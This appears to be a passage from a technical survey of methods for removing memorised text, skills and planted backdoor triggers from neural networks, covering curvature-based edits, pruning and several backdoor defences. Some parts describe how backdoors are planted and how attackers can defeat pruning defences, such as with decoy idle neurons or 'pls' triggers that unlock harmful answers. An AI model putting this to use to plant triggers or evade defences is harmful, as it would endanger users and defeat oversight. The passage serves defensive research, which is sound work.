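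Unlike most removal methods, the curvature edit deletes whatever affects the average error least, as compression does, on the assumption that this is where memorised content lies. But the ranking doesn't account for the size of a coefficient, so the edit may delete a large one whose removal would noticeably raise the error. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, an outside project that aims to reproduce the edit on a smaller model, proposes multiplying each product by the squared coefficient. It lists the original paper's figures as its expected results and gives no measurements of its own.

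### Sharp for one example, flat on average

Earlier researchers found that the error on a memorised example has unusually high curvature, because a small change to the relevant weights ruins the recitation. Looking for memorised content in the flattest directions therefore seems odd.

The two findings are compatible because one concerns the error on a single example and the other the average over many. Suppose the data contain 10,000 examples, and one memorised example has a curvature of 500 along a direction that no other example uses. The average curvature along that direction is 0.05. A direction that handles grammar might have a curvature of only 2 on every example, but its average would also be 2, which is forty times as high.

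Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, write that averaging dilutes the directions peculiar to single examples by a factor of roughly the number of examples. This is more accurate than Merullo and colleagues' statement that these directions largely cancel in the average. This kind of curvature is an average of squares, so it has no negative terms to cancel the positive ones.

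Dilution requires different memorised examples to use different directions. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) cites earlier evidence that they do, and that these directions are close to perpendicular. If this explanation is right, text that occurs very often in the training data should be an exception, because many copies would raise the average. After the edit, a 7-billion-parameter model no longer gave the first sentence of *Harry Potter* correctly and placed Privet Drive in London, but it still recited the opening of the United States Constitution. These two cases are consistent with the explanation but do not prove it.

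Merullo and colleagues also tested the idea by measuring how strongly memorised and other text activated different input patterns. In one layer of the same model, memorised text activated the half of the patterns with the lowest curvature 23% more strongly than other text did, while other text activated the tenth with the highest curvature 26% more strongly. The separation is only partial, so an edit that removes low-curvature directions will also affect text the model has not memorised.

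*CrispEdit* (2026) uses the same kind of decomposition to add information to a model instead of removing it. It restricts edits to the low-curvature pairs so that the edits disturb the model's general abilities as little as possible.

### How much recitation it stopped

The main test used OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with public training data. Merullo and colleagues collected 1,000 passages from those data that the model could continue word for word for 48 tokens. They used half to choose each method's settings and half to test the result. A second test used 512 historical quotations that had no role in choosing the settings, and the model had to complete only the last eight tokens of each.

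The curvature edit was compared with two other methods. BalancedSubnet trains a mask over single weights. Singular-value truncation splits a weight matrix into a sum of simple directions, each with a strength called its singular value, and deletes the weakest ones. Truncation needs data only to choose its settings.

| Method | Exact recitation, training passages | Exact recitation, quotations | Perplexity |
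|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Singular-value truncation | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

All three methods nearly stopped recitation of the training passages and raised perplexity by about a fifth, but they differed widely on the quotations. BalancedSubnet was trained on passages from the model's training data, and much of its effect didn't carry over to the quotations. The curvature edit isn't targeted at particular texts, so it suppressed the quotations too. The gap was similar for near-exact recitations, in which at least three quarters of the tokens match, with rates of 24% for the curvature edit and 79% for BalancedSubnet.

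The curvature edit is the better choice for a company that wants its model to recite less of everything, but not for someone who wants a single phone number removed, because the method offers no way to select the number and spare the quotations. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain-language account of the work, acknowledges that the method can be "heavy-handed" and may miss some memorised examples.

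Steps 1 to 5 use only ordinary text, but the method also needs some labelled examples to decide which matrices to edit and how much to keep. Merullo and colleagues tried combinations of up to three of the model's 32 layers, with values of ρ from 0.6 to 0.9, and used known memorised passages to pick the best. They chose layers 23 to 25 and ρ = 0.6, and edited two of the three matrices in each feed-forward block. They hope a better understanding will make the labelled passages unnecessary.

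The content was also still partly accessible. When the testers made positional changes to the prompts, the average length of an exact match rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. Merullo and colleagues consider the method fairly robust, because similar changes had raised the average to about 35 tokens for two older methods. They don't claim full removal, and they expect memorised text to return after further training.

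Singular-value truncation did almost as well as the curvature edit on this model, but in principle the curvature statistics can matter a great deal. If we delete the weaker of the two singular directions in the small example, the response to the memorised text changes only from (4, 0) to about (3.9, 0.7). Truncation preserves most of this response because it is strong in the weights, and the weights alone don't show that it is rare in the data. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the strong directions of real matrices may tend to match the common input patterns, though they did not test this. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage on the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, which still recited 28% of quotations after the edit and 40% after truncation, at about the same perplexity.

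### The loss of arithmetic and rare facts

Perplexity gives a poor picture of what the edited model lost. Merullo and colleagues also ran a range of standard tests and compared the scores with those of the original model:

| Kind of task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions from memory ("closed-book" facts) | 74–86% |
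| Arithmetic and mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Accuracy on some types of reasoning problems changed more than the ranges show. It rose from 76% to 81% on problems that ask for the value of a logical expression such as "not true and false", and fell from 71% to 62% on problems that ask whether a series of moves leads back to the starting point.

The damage to arithmetic was fairly specific. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the score fell from 67.5% to 44.7%. In one problem, three cities have 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The edited model worked out the three numbers in the same words as the original, then gave their sum as 220 instead of 260. On a harder exam-style test, the mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while the computer science score stayed at about 26%.

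Among facts, the rare ones suffered most. Accuracy on the names of companies' chief executives fell by 78% relative to the original model, while accuracy on the largest cities of countries barely changed. (The ranking by rarity is rough, because it relies on an indirect measure from an earlier OLMo model.)

BalancedSubnet did much less harm to arithmetic and knowledge of facts. It scored 61.0% on GSM8K and 77.9% on PopQA, a test of factual recall on which the curvature edit scored 59.8% and the original model 80.7%. The curvature edit's advantage on unseen quotations therefore came with a much larger loss of facts and arithmetic. But BalancedSubnet reduced accuracy at sorting words from 13.6% to 0.4%, while the curvature edit left it unchanged. The model edited with BalancedSubnet also often responded to the opening of a memorised passage by writing "measure" over and over.

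Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations for the arithmetic errors. The model may have memorised many individual sums, or it may calculate with precise mechanisms that are involved in processing few training texts. Their results don't show which explanation is right. In either case, low average curvature shows only that few examples depend on a direction, and a developer may want to keep the model's ability to handle those examples.

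### Image classifiers and the 2026 follow-up

The edit did better on image classifiers. Merullo and colleagues trained one on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, after giving 10% of the training pictures random labels. The model could learn those labels only by memorising them. Editing its first and last feed-forward blocks had these effects:

| Measure | Before | Curvature edit | Singular-value truncation |
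|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised wrong labels repeated | 81.6% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| True labels given to the mislabelled pictures | 10.5% | 66.5% | 58.9% |
| Accuracy on new pictures | 67.0% | 71.7% | 67.8% |

The edited model recognised new pictures more accurately than the original, but the edit recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong labels. A model trained on correct labels throughout reached 77.2%.

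A likely reason for the difference from language models is that the memorised labels were false. A company's chief executive and a wrong label on a single picture are both details that few training examples share, but losing the wrong label improves the model. Bernstein and colleagues analyse this trade-off in a simple linear model. Each of *n* examples has *r* informative features and *d* "barcode" features, which are random numbers that identify the example and have no connection with the right answer. Some of the labels contain errors, and the model uses the barcodes to fit them. Deleting the barcode weights after training reduces the expected squared error on new examples by

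$$\Delta R=\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n-r-d-1}$$

where σ² is the total variance of the label errors. With *n* = 1,000, *r* = 10 and *d* = 300, the gain is about 44% of that variance.

In a real network nobody knows which directions are barcodes, so the edit has to select directions by their variance in the data. The barcodes have a variance of 1, and in a finite sample an informative feature can't be distinguished from them by variance if its own is below $1+\sqrt{d/(n-r)}$, about 1.55 here. Removing the low-variance directions therefore removes useful information too. If few labels are wrong, this loss outweighs the benefit of removing the barcodes, and it is best to remove nothing. This result is for a linear classifier with wrong labels, but it suggests why the same edit would harm a language model, whose rare facts are mostly correct.

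Bernstein and colleagues also repeated the experiment on small networks, using the exact curvature within each layer instead of K-FAC. They added 500 randomly labelled pictures of noise to the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When they kept only the top 45 directions in the first layer, accuracy on real photographs was close to its maximum, but the network gave fewer than 30% of the noise pictures the labels it had learned in training. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of picture rose together as they kept more directions, so no cut-off could separate them. The main effect therefore doesn't depend on the K-FAC approximation, but a developer has to find the right layer.

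In a second experiment, Bernstein and colleagues gave 10% of the real photographs wrong labels and computed the curvature twice, once from only the correctly labelled photographs and once from the full training data. When they edited all the layers together, they got a good separation with the clean data but not with the full data, which worked only in some individual layers. Editing the whole network therefore required clean data, which a developer would find hard to assemble without knowing which examples are bad. This may be less of a problem for language models, where word-for-word memorised passages are probably a much smaller part of the text, and Merullo and colleagues did succeed with a random sample of training text.

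The same group trained small transformers on a set of regression problems until they had memorised the problems. Removing low-curvature directions from a feed-forward block then recovered about half of the performance on new problems that the network had lost since it began to memorise. Removing them from the attention part of the same layer only made performance worse. This supports Merullo and colleagues' choice to edit feed-forward matrices.

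Bernstein and colleagues stress that editing by average curvature cannot delete chosen examples. They also tried a more targeted version, which computes the curvature for one picture alone and removes its sharpest directions. After this edit, the network was more likely to misclassify the chosen picture if it had memorised it, and accuracy on other photographs fell only slightly. But targeting one noise picture harmed the others. Removing nine directions reduced accuracy on the whole set of noise pictures from 100% to 76%.

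### AI Engram

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, remove directions that belong to a chosen forget set. ("Engram" is a term from neuroscience for the physical trace of a memory.) They run the model once on the forget set and on a retain set. For each weight matrix, they add up the products of all pairs of inputs, which gives a matrix $\Sigma_f$ for the forget set and $\Sigma_r$ for the retain set. The edited matrix is

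$$W_{\text{new}}=W-\alpha\,W\,\Sigma_f\,(\Sigma_f+\Sigma_r)^{\dagger}$$

where α sets the strength of the edit, and the dagger marks a version of the matrix inverse that ignores input patterns absent from both sets.

If the forget and retain sets share the same input patterns, the edit with α = 1 removes a fraction *f*/(*f* + *r*) of the matrix's response to each pattern, where *f* and *r* are the pattern's total squared strengths in the forget set and the retain set. In the small example, suppose (1, 1) has a strength of 1 in the forget set and 99 in the retain set, while (1, −1) has strengths of 9 and 1. The edit then removes 1% of the response to ordinary text, which goes from (10, 2) to (9.9, 1.98), and 90% of the response to the memorised text, which goes from (4, 0) to (0.4, 0).

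The method computes no gradients, so it doesn't account for how much each output pattern affects the error. Kwon and colleagues show that it matches a curvature-based update if the error is equally sensitive to every output. The strengths are sums over examples, so a larger retain sample weakens the edit unless the developer raises α.

Their main language test used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about fictional authors. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about 1.2 billion parameters, on the whole set, then tried to remove 10% of it. The standard of comparison was a model fine-tuned only on the other 90%. With a separate strength for each matrix, AI Engram gave these results beside AltPO, the fine-tuning method with the best overall score:

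| Measure | AI Engram | AltPO |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining exact memorisation (0 is best) | 0.028 | 0.095 |
| Ability retained (1 is best) | 0.926 | 0.986 |
| Privacy (1 is best) | 0.645 | 0.955 |
| Overall (1 is best) | 0.818 | 0.955 |

AI Engram removed more of the exact wording than any of the eight fine-tuning methods in the comparison. But by the retraining standard, it did clearly worse than the best of them on the privacy score, which measures how well an attacker can distinguish the edited model from the comparison model by their scores on the deleted examples. AI Engram is faster, though, and Kwon and colleagues report that the edit takes about two minutes, compared with tens of minutes to an hour for fine-tuning.

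The model may have lost ability partly because the formula removes part of the matrix's whole response to the forget set, including what the model had learned before it saw the fictional authors. Kwon and colleagues tried subtracting only from the change that fine-tuning made to the weights, but the overall score fell to 0.446. They attribute the failure to interactions between layers, since an edit to one layer changes the inputs to the next and the simple formula does not correct for this.

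Kwon and colleagues also tested methods for removing one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes from image classifiers. They scored each method by how closely the resulting model's accuracy matched that of a retrained model, with 1 as a perfect match. AI Engram scored 0.984 with the best value of α, and ordinary fine-tuning on the other nine classes scored 0.952. But they chose every method's settings by comparison with the retrained model, which a developer who wants to avoid retraining would not have. With α set to 1, AI Engram scored 0.930.

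## Removing skills and planted triggers

A developer who wants to stop a model from reciting a passage usually has the passage, and few other outputs depend on it. But the model may store the passage redundantly, so that some weights can still produce it after others are removed. A skill such as programming is much broader and relies on abilities that other skills also need, such as handling numbers, so few weights may matter only for programming. A planted trigger, or backdoor, is narrow because it changes the model's behaviour only when a particular cue appears. But the developer usually doesn't know the cue, and so has no forget set for computing scores. The weights involved may also affect the model's behaviour when the cue is absent.

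### Removing the ability to write code

Pochinkov and Schoots tested their activation score on three families of text-generating models (OPT, Galactica and Pythia) and on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. The models ranged from 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the main experiment, the forget set was program code from GitHub, and the retain set was the Pile, a large collection of general text, with most of the code filtered out. After each round of pruning feed-forward neurons, they measured how often the model's first choice for the next token was correct.

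In the largest OPT model, pruning that lowered accuracy on code by about 80% also lowered accuracy on general text by 20%. Milder pruning lowered accuracy on code by about 35% and on general text by 5%. When perplexity on code had risen 64-fold, perplexity on general text had doubled, a much larger rise than the curvature edit caused.

The method worked less well when the two sets were more alike, so Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text. Image classifiers gave the cleanest results. Pruning a 100-class classifier to remove the class "rocket" reduced its accuracy on rockets from 93.9% to zero, while accuracy on the other classes fell only from 89.8% to 89.4%. An attack that tries to recognise training pictures identified 98.6% of the rocket pictures as training data before pruning and 3.8% afterwards, close to the 3.2% for a retrained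 model. A classifier can lose one label with little effect on the others, but a language model uses much of the same grammar and vocabulary for code comments as for ordinary prose.

Pochinkov and Schoots also compared pruning feed-forward neurons with pruning single channels inside attention heads. The table gives the largest gap they found between the drop in accuracy on code and the drop on general text, so a higher number means more selective pruning.

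| Model | Feed-forward neurons | Attention channels |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica 1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa 355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |

Feed-forward neurons separated the skills better than attention channels in three of the four models and equally well in Pythia. Removing whole attention heads was the least selective option in the three text-writing models. Pythia is the only one of the four trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons during training. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout makes neurons more specialised, although they had expected it to spread each skill over more neurons. The models also differ in other ways, such as their training data, so a proper test would need two models that differ only in dropout.

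Pochinkov and Schoots also tried to remove toxic language. They gave GPT-2 Large a provocative opening phrase and generated 1,000 comments. Removing 6.5% of the attention channels lowered the share of toxic comments from 3.5% to 0.3%, while perplexity rose from 18.0 to 18.5. In Llama 2 7B, removing 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention channels lowered the share from 1.5% to zero. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 33.6% to 33.0%. But after a second cut of the same size, the model broke down, with an MMLU score of zero and a perplexity above 100,000. This happened only when the cuts included feed-forward neurons, and Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that they had removed a few critical neurons with very large activations.

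These experiments leave it uncertain how deep the removal goes. Each toxicity test used a single opening phrase, so the tests provide little evidence about whether the removal meets the stress standard. Pochinkov and Schoots also do not know whether a model pruned on code has lost its knowledge of programming or only the ability to handle text formatted like code.

### Neurons that serve several skills

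Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, tried the same pruning method on four language models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. They used school mathematics problems and Python exercises, one as the forget set and the other as the retain set. Pruning could remove mathematics and keep Python, but when they tried the reverse, pruning only 0.01% of the neurons (about 46 in Llama 3 8B) turned the output into nonsense.

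Li, Sun and Weng think the likely cause is neurons shared by mathematics and programming. They show two neurons in a small Gemma model that respond strongly to both programming keywords and numbers. But losing such neurons would more likely produce wrong answers to mathematics problems than nonsense. The breakdown looks more like the one in Llama 2, and the retain set may have contributed to it. Because that set contained only mathematics problems, the score could not measure a neuron's importance for other kinds of text.

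Their first alternative, Neuron Adjust, changes activations while the model runs and leaves the weights alone. For each neuron it records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the input sum on the forget set (*f*) and the retain set (*r*). If a new value *v* looks more typical of the forget set, the method usually replaces it with

$$v'=\mu_r-\sigma_r\,\frac{v-\mu_f}{\sigma_f}$$

Suppose a neuron has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 on Python, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on mathematics. A value of 4 is one standard deviation above the Python mean, so it becomes −0.5, one standard deviation below the mathematics mean. The neuron still works normally on values typical of mathematics, whereas pruning would disable it on those values too.

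The second alternative, Key Space Detection, makes the model abstain. It records the usual range of every neuron in a feed-forward block on the forget set. If every neuron stays within its range on a new question, the model stops and prints "Your query is not valid." In most tests this lowered scores on the unwanted skill by more than 80%, and scores on other skills and MMLU by less than 10%.

These results show that a developer can block a skill with less damage than pruning causes, but not that the skill is gone. Both methods leave every weight in place, and anyone with a copy of the model can switch them off. They suit a company that runs the model on its own servers better than one that publishes the weights. Overlap between skills also remained a problem for Neuron Adjust. When Li, Sun and Weng used it to remove German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic from Llama 3 8B, performance in one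 or more of the other languages also fell considerably.

### How a trigger can occupy idle neurons

An attacker plants a trigger by adding a cue to some training examples and mislabelling them. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) reproduced such an attack on a face recogniser. They pasted a particular pair of sunglasses onto pictures of 180 people and labelled them all as one target person. The trained network identified everyone wearing the sunglasses as the target. It still recognised 97.8% of ordinary pictures correctly, so a customer who tested it only on those would notice nothing wrong.

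The network has to respond wrongly to faces with the sunglasses and normally to other faces. It can do this with a neuron that outputs zero on ordinary faces. Let *s* be the strength of the sunglasses pattern in a picture, and suppose the neuron outputs *s* − 1, or zero if that is negative. For an ordinary face with *s* = 0.5, the neuron outputs 0. For a face with the sunglasses and *s* = 3, it outputs 2, and an outgoing weight of 10 adds 20 to the target person's score. Removing this neuron disables the trigger and changes nothing for the ordinary face.

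This suggests a pruning rule that needs no forget set. Liu and colleagues ran ordinary inputs through the network and removed neurons from one late layer in order of average activation, starting with the least active. The first neurons removed were idle on all inputs, so removing them had no effect. Next came those that responded only to the trigger, and finally those needed for ordinary inputs. The procedure stopped when ordinary accuracy had dropped by 4%. By then the sunglasses trigger had failed completely, and the success rate of a noise trigger in a speech recogniser had fallen from 77% to 13%. A sticky note on traffic signs still caused errors 35% of the time, down from 98%. The triggers failed only after the procedure had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons.

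Liu and colleagues then showed how an attacker can defeat the rule. The attacker trains a clean network, removes its idle neurons, and plants the trigger in the rest, which forces the trigger to share neurons with ordinary work. The attacker then puts the idle neurons back as decoys. When a defender pruned in order of activity against the sunglasses attack, the network's ordinary accuracy fell below 23% before the trigger stopped working. Planting a trigger therefore commonly produces idle neurons, but it doesn't have to.

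Their remedy was to prune first and then fine-tune on clean data. Fine-tuning alone hardly changes neurons that are idle on clean inputs, because their gradients are zero, but it does change neurons that respond to both the trigger and clean inputs. In the speech recogniser, the combination lowered the original attack's success rate to 2% and the adapted attack's to zero, compared with about 44% and 52% after fine-tuning alone.

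Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, look for neurons that are easy to activate. An optimiser changes each neuron's weights and bias (the constant added to its sum) by up to 40% to maximise the error on clean pictures. In the example above, raising the weight on *s* from 1 to 1.4 and the constant from −1 to −0.6 raises the output for the ordinary face from 0 to 0.1, so the target's score rises even without sunglasses. Networks with a planted trigger lost accuracy more easily under such changes than clean networks did, and most of their errors misclassified pictures as the attacker's target.

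To find the sensitive neurons, Wu and Wang train a mask *m* over the neurons. Leaving out the constants, the objective is

$$\min_m\;\Big[\alpha\,L(m\odot w)+(1-\alpha)\max_{|\delta|\le 0.4}L\big((m+\delta)\odot w\big)\Big]$$

where δ contains the relative changes to the neurons' weights *w*, *L* is the error on clean data, and α is 0.2. The first term protects normal accuracy, and the second penalises the mask for keeping neurons whose disturbance does great harm. With only 500 clean pictures and no fine-tuning, the method reduced five of six attacks on a small image classifier to below 1% success and the sixth to about 4%. It cost 1.5 percentage points of ordinary accuracy on average. In one test it removed 233 of the network's 4,810 neurons, a far more precise cut than the idle-neuron rule makes.

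### Triggers in language models

Researchers still use the idle-neuron rule as a comparison method. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) applies it to language models with the same 4% limit. But language models can have subtler triggers than a pair of sunglasses, such as a sentence structure or a biblical style. In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025) planted both kinds of trigger in BERT models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. They then compared six ways of choosing, without using the trigger, which attention heads to remove.

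After ordinary fine-tuning, the sentence-structure trigger made the model label 41.7% of negative reviews as positive. The best pruning method reduced this to 31.7%, while accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at about 92%. For the style trigger, the best pruning method reduced the rate from 35.4% to 28.1%. Pruning added little, however, because fine-tuning with a higher learning rate, which changes the weights more at each step, reduced the rates to 33.4% and 28.2% without it. Some of the remaining errors may not come from the planted trigger, since rewriting a review in biblical style could also confuse a clean model.

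Attention heads play some part in triggers. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes heads whose attention shifts when the trigger is present. Removing one type of these heads improved accuracy on film reviews containing the trigger by 22.29%. The experiment tested how much the heads contribute and was not proposed as a defence. It used knowledge of the trigger that a defender would lack.

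Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *ToxScreen*. They built about 800 text-generating models with planted triggers, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters. In some, adding a word such as "pls" makes the model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. In others, the trigger makes the tone of the answers strongly negative. They removed attention heads, feed-forward layers or single weights and measured how this affected the triggers and MMLU scores.

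Removing half of the heads lowered the average success of the refusal triggers from about 21% to 10%, and removing half of the feed-forward layers lowered it to 7%. MMLU accuracy fell from 58% to between 43% and 45%. Hughes and colleagues conclude that these triggers depend on a sparser set of weights than general knowledge does. The difference is smaller than it looks because guessing gives about 25% on MMLU. The models lost roughly 40% of their margin over guessing, while the triggers lost between half and two thirds of their success.

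The tone triggers showed no such advantage. Similar cuts lowered their success from 46% to about 26%, again a relative loss of roughly 40%. When the researchers removed 90%, the negative tone became more frequent, at 61% to 81%, even though MMLU accuracy fell to chance. Part of the contrast may come from how the tests define success. A harmful answer must be coherent enough to carry out the request, so general damage lowers the score, but a badly damaged model can still sound negative.

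A trigger can also be broader than the attacker intended. One of the models learned to respond to various phrases for Joe Biden, but the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the same behaviour up to 97% of the time. A defender who tests only the original trigger could therefore miss much of what remains after pruning.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, report much better results with a method called DeCNIP, which first creates a substitute for the missing trigger:

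1. Start with the string "!!!" and replace its tokens, guided by gradients, until the model responds to harmful requests with that string in front much as it responds to harmless ones. Keep the strings that often elicit harmful answers.
2. Compare each feed-forward neuron's average activation with and without these strings. Select neurons whose activation rises sharply (for example from 2 to 3.5) or, in some matrices, changes sign.
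3. Multiply the weights of the selected neurons by a small factor.

Across five models and four attacks, the method cut the average success rate of the original triggers from 65% to 2.5%. It changed about 0.1% of the neurons, and the models kept about 97% of their normal performance. Three existing pruning methods, including the original version of Wanda, which was designed to shrink models, left success rates of about 30%. After fine-tuning, the success rate was 1% to 3% in three of the models but more than 50% in the two Llama models.

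DeCNIP weakens the selected neurons rather than fully pruning them, using a factor that the paper gives as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another. When Li, Han and colleagues pruned them fully by setting the factor to zero, the triggers stayed suppressed but normal performance collapsed, so the model must also need these neurons for ordinary tasks. The defender also had an advantage in the test, because the threshold for accepting a string in step 1 was 90% of the original trigger's success rate, which a real defender would not know.

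Step 1 also probably does not find the planted trigger. The strings it finds are mostly gibberish, unrelated in meaning to the original triggers. Hughes and colleagues tested three similar gradient-based searches, which never recovered the planted trigger and instead produced strings that make models answer harmful requests in general. DeCNIP may therefore weaken neurons that help any such string get past the model's refusals, which would explain why the original triggers stop working too. If so, its success gives little reason to expect it to remove a trigger that changes the model's tone.

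## Whether memorised content sits in a few parameters

Pruning can remove a memorised text completely only if a small set of weights holds it and the model needs those weights for little else. Stopping the model from reciting the text doesn't prove either condition. Suppose 20 neurons each add 1 to a memorised token's score, and the rest of the network gives a different token a score of 19.5. The memorised token wins by 20 to 19.5. Removing any one of the 20 neurons lowers its score to 19 and stops the recitation, but the other 19 neurons still add to that score. The number of neurons that must be removed to change an output therefore depends on the margin between the two scores, and the content may occupy many more weights than were removed.

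### Wrong labels in image classifiers

Image classifiers can store memorised odd examples outside their last few layers, where researchers used to think they were held. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) tested classifiers that had learned wrong labels for 10% of their training pictures. They reset one layer to its starting values, froze the others, and retrained that layer on only the correctly labelled pictures. For most layers, including the last few, the classifier went back to giving nearly all the mislabelled pictures their wrong labels, so the other layers must have held enough information to reproduce those labels.

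Maini and colleagues then searched for individual neurons with the Greedy rule, removing one at a time until the classifier changed its answer for a given picture. In convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters all over a picture, they removed a filter's whole output. Changing the answer took 5.1 removals on average for pictures with memorised wrong labels, compared with 15.7 for correctly labelled pictures. More than 90% of the wrongly labelled pictures needed fewer than ten. The removals for these pictures also did less harm to accuracy on the other training pictures. The removed neurons were in several layers, mostly the same ones for both kinds of picture.

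Maini and colleagues conclude that a few neurons dispersed over the network are responsible for each memorised label. But the count could be low partly because the memorised label outscores the right one by only a narrow margin, as in the example of the 20 neurons. A mislabelled picture of a cat still looks like a cat, so much of the network probably supports the right label, and removing a few neurons may be enough to restore it. A classifier also has to store only one label per picture, whereas a language model that recites a passage has to get dozens of tokens right in a row.

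### Deleting neurons for a single passage

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, ran a similar test on language models. They collected passages that the models could recite, used several methods to select feed-forward neurons for one passage at a time, and switched those neurons off. They measured how many tokens the model still predicted correctly in that passage and in the other memorised ones. The table shows the results for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters when 0.5% of the neurons in each layer were switched off.

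| Selection method | Fall in accuracy on the target passage | Fall on other memorised passages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained mask (Hard Concrete) | 57.7 points | 14.7 points |
| Trained mask (Slimming) | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Slopes at several points, as in DEPN | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Activations | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random choice | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The selected neurons matter far more to the target passage than random ones do. Trained masks were the most effective at removing the target passage, probably because training tests many removals together. But they also did the most damage to other memorised passages, and the damage tended to affect similar text. In GPT-2 XL, removing the neurons for one mailing address made the model worse at reciting other addresses. Removing those for poems, Shakespeare or the Bible also made it worse at reciting the others.

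Chang and colleagues suggest that the selection methods may be imprecise, or that the model may use the same neurons for several related texts. In the second case, a better selection method would not help, because no set of neurons would be used for one address alone.

The same study also found that removing 0.1% of the neurons in each of 47 layers erased much more of the target passage than removing the same number from a single layer. The one exception was a layer at the bottom of the network, where the cut also ruined the other passages. So even when a small share of neurons has a large effect on a passage, those neurons are not concentrated in one layer.

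### Where natural text is stored

Studies disagree about which layers matter most for memorisation. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) describes some findings that point to the lower layers and others in which switching off attention blocks in the highest layers reduced recitation. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) attributes the disagreement partly to different definitions and experimental setups. In its experiments on models trained to memorise wrong labels in 12 language classification tasks, the layers involved depended on the task.

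Some of these findings may describe different stages of the same process. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) proposes that early layers prepare the exact recall and later layers turn it into output probabilities. If so, pruning either the early or the later layers could stop the recitation, but pruning only the later layers would leave the preparation intact.

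In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) used versions of Pythia models saved during training to estimate how much updates to each group of parameters would reduce the error on a memorised passage. The lower layers contributed most. Intervening on a small set of influential parameters, mostly in the lower attention and feed-forward layers, stopped the final model from reproducing the passages. This is some of the better evidence that naturally trained models store memorised content in a few parameters, though it rests on only 32 passages of each kind.

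Eichin and colleagues also found that updates from other training data tended to undo the memorisation of passages that occurred more than five times, so the model needed the repetition to keep them. For memorised passages that occurred at most five times, those updates were roughly perpendicular to the directions that mattered for the passage. Passages the model had not memorised showed the same pattern, so it is not a sign of memorisation. The pattern might make a rare private record easier to remove without harming other content, but such a direction may involve too many weights for pruning to remove it.

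In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) found in a controlled experiment that memorised natural-sounding text became entangled with general language abilities and was hard to remove afterwards. By contrast, *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) describes a fairly clean separation, in which feed-forward layers store what is specific to a sequence and attention heads learn reusable patterns. However, its models memorised random strings of zeros and ones, which share no grammar or vocabulary with other text, so real passages may be less separable than this result suggests.

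*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compared models using the same data and the same three unlearning methods. With each method, models whose representations overlapped less gave a better balance between forgetting and retained ability. A developer therefore needs to know both how many weights are selected and what else depends on them.

Knowledge of some concepts seems to be stored in a small set of parameters. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, translated individual weight vectors into the words they promote and identified those that corresponded to a recognisable concept. Disabling such a vector removed the associated knowledge, while existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors. But the benchmark includes only concepts for which they had found a vector, so it doesn't show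 how many concepts lack one. The study also tested knowledge of concepts, which is different from memorising the exact wording of a passage.

### Why a successful edit does not prove the location

It seems natural to check a proposed location by editing the model there and seeing whether the content changes. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that this check can be misleading. They used a method called causal tracing, which works as follows:

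1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record its internal activations. In this example it gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the representation of "The Space Needle". The probability fell to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers. If the probability recovers, those layers carry information about the fact.

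They did this for 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. Then they used ROME, a method that edits one feed-forward matrix, to replace each fact with a false one. If tracing had identified the best place to edit, edits should have worked better in layers with a larger tracing effect. In the layer where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

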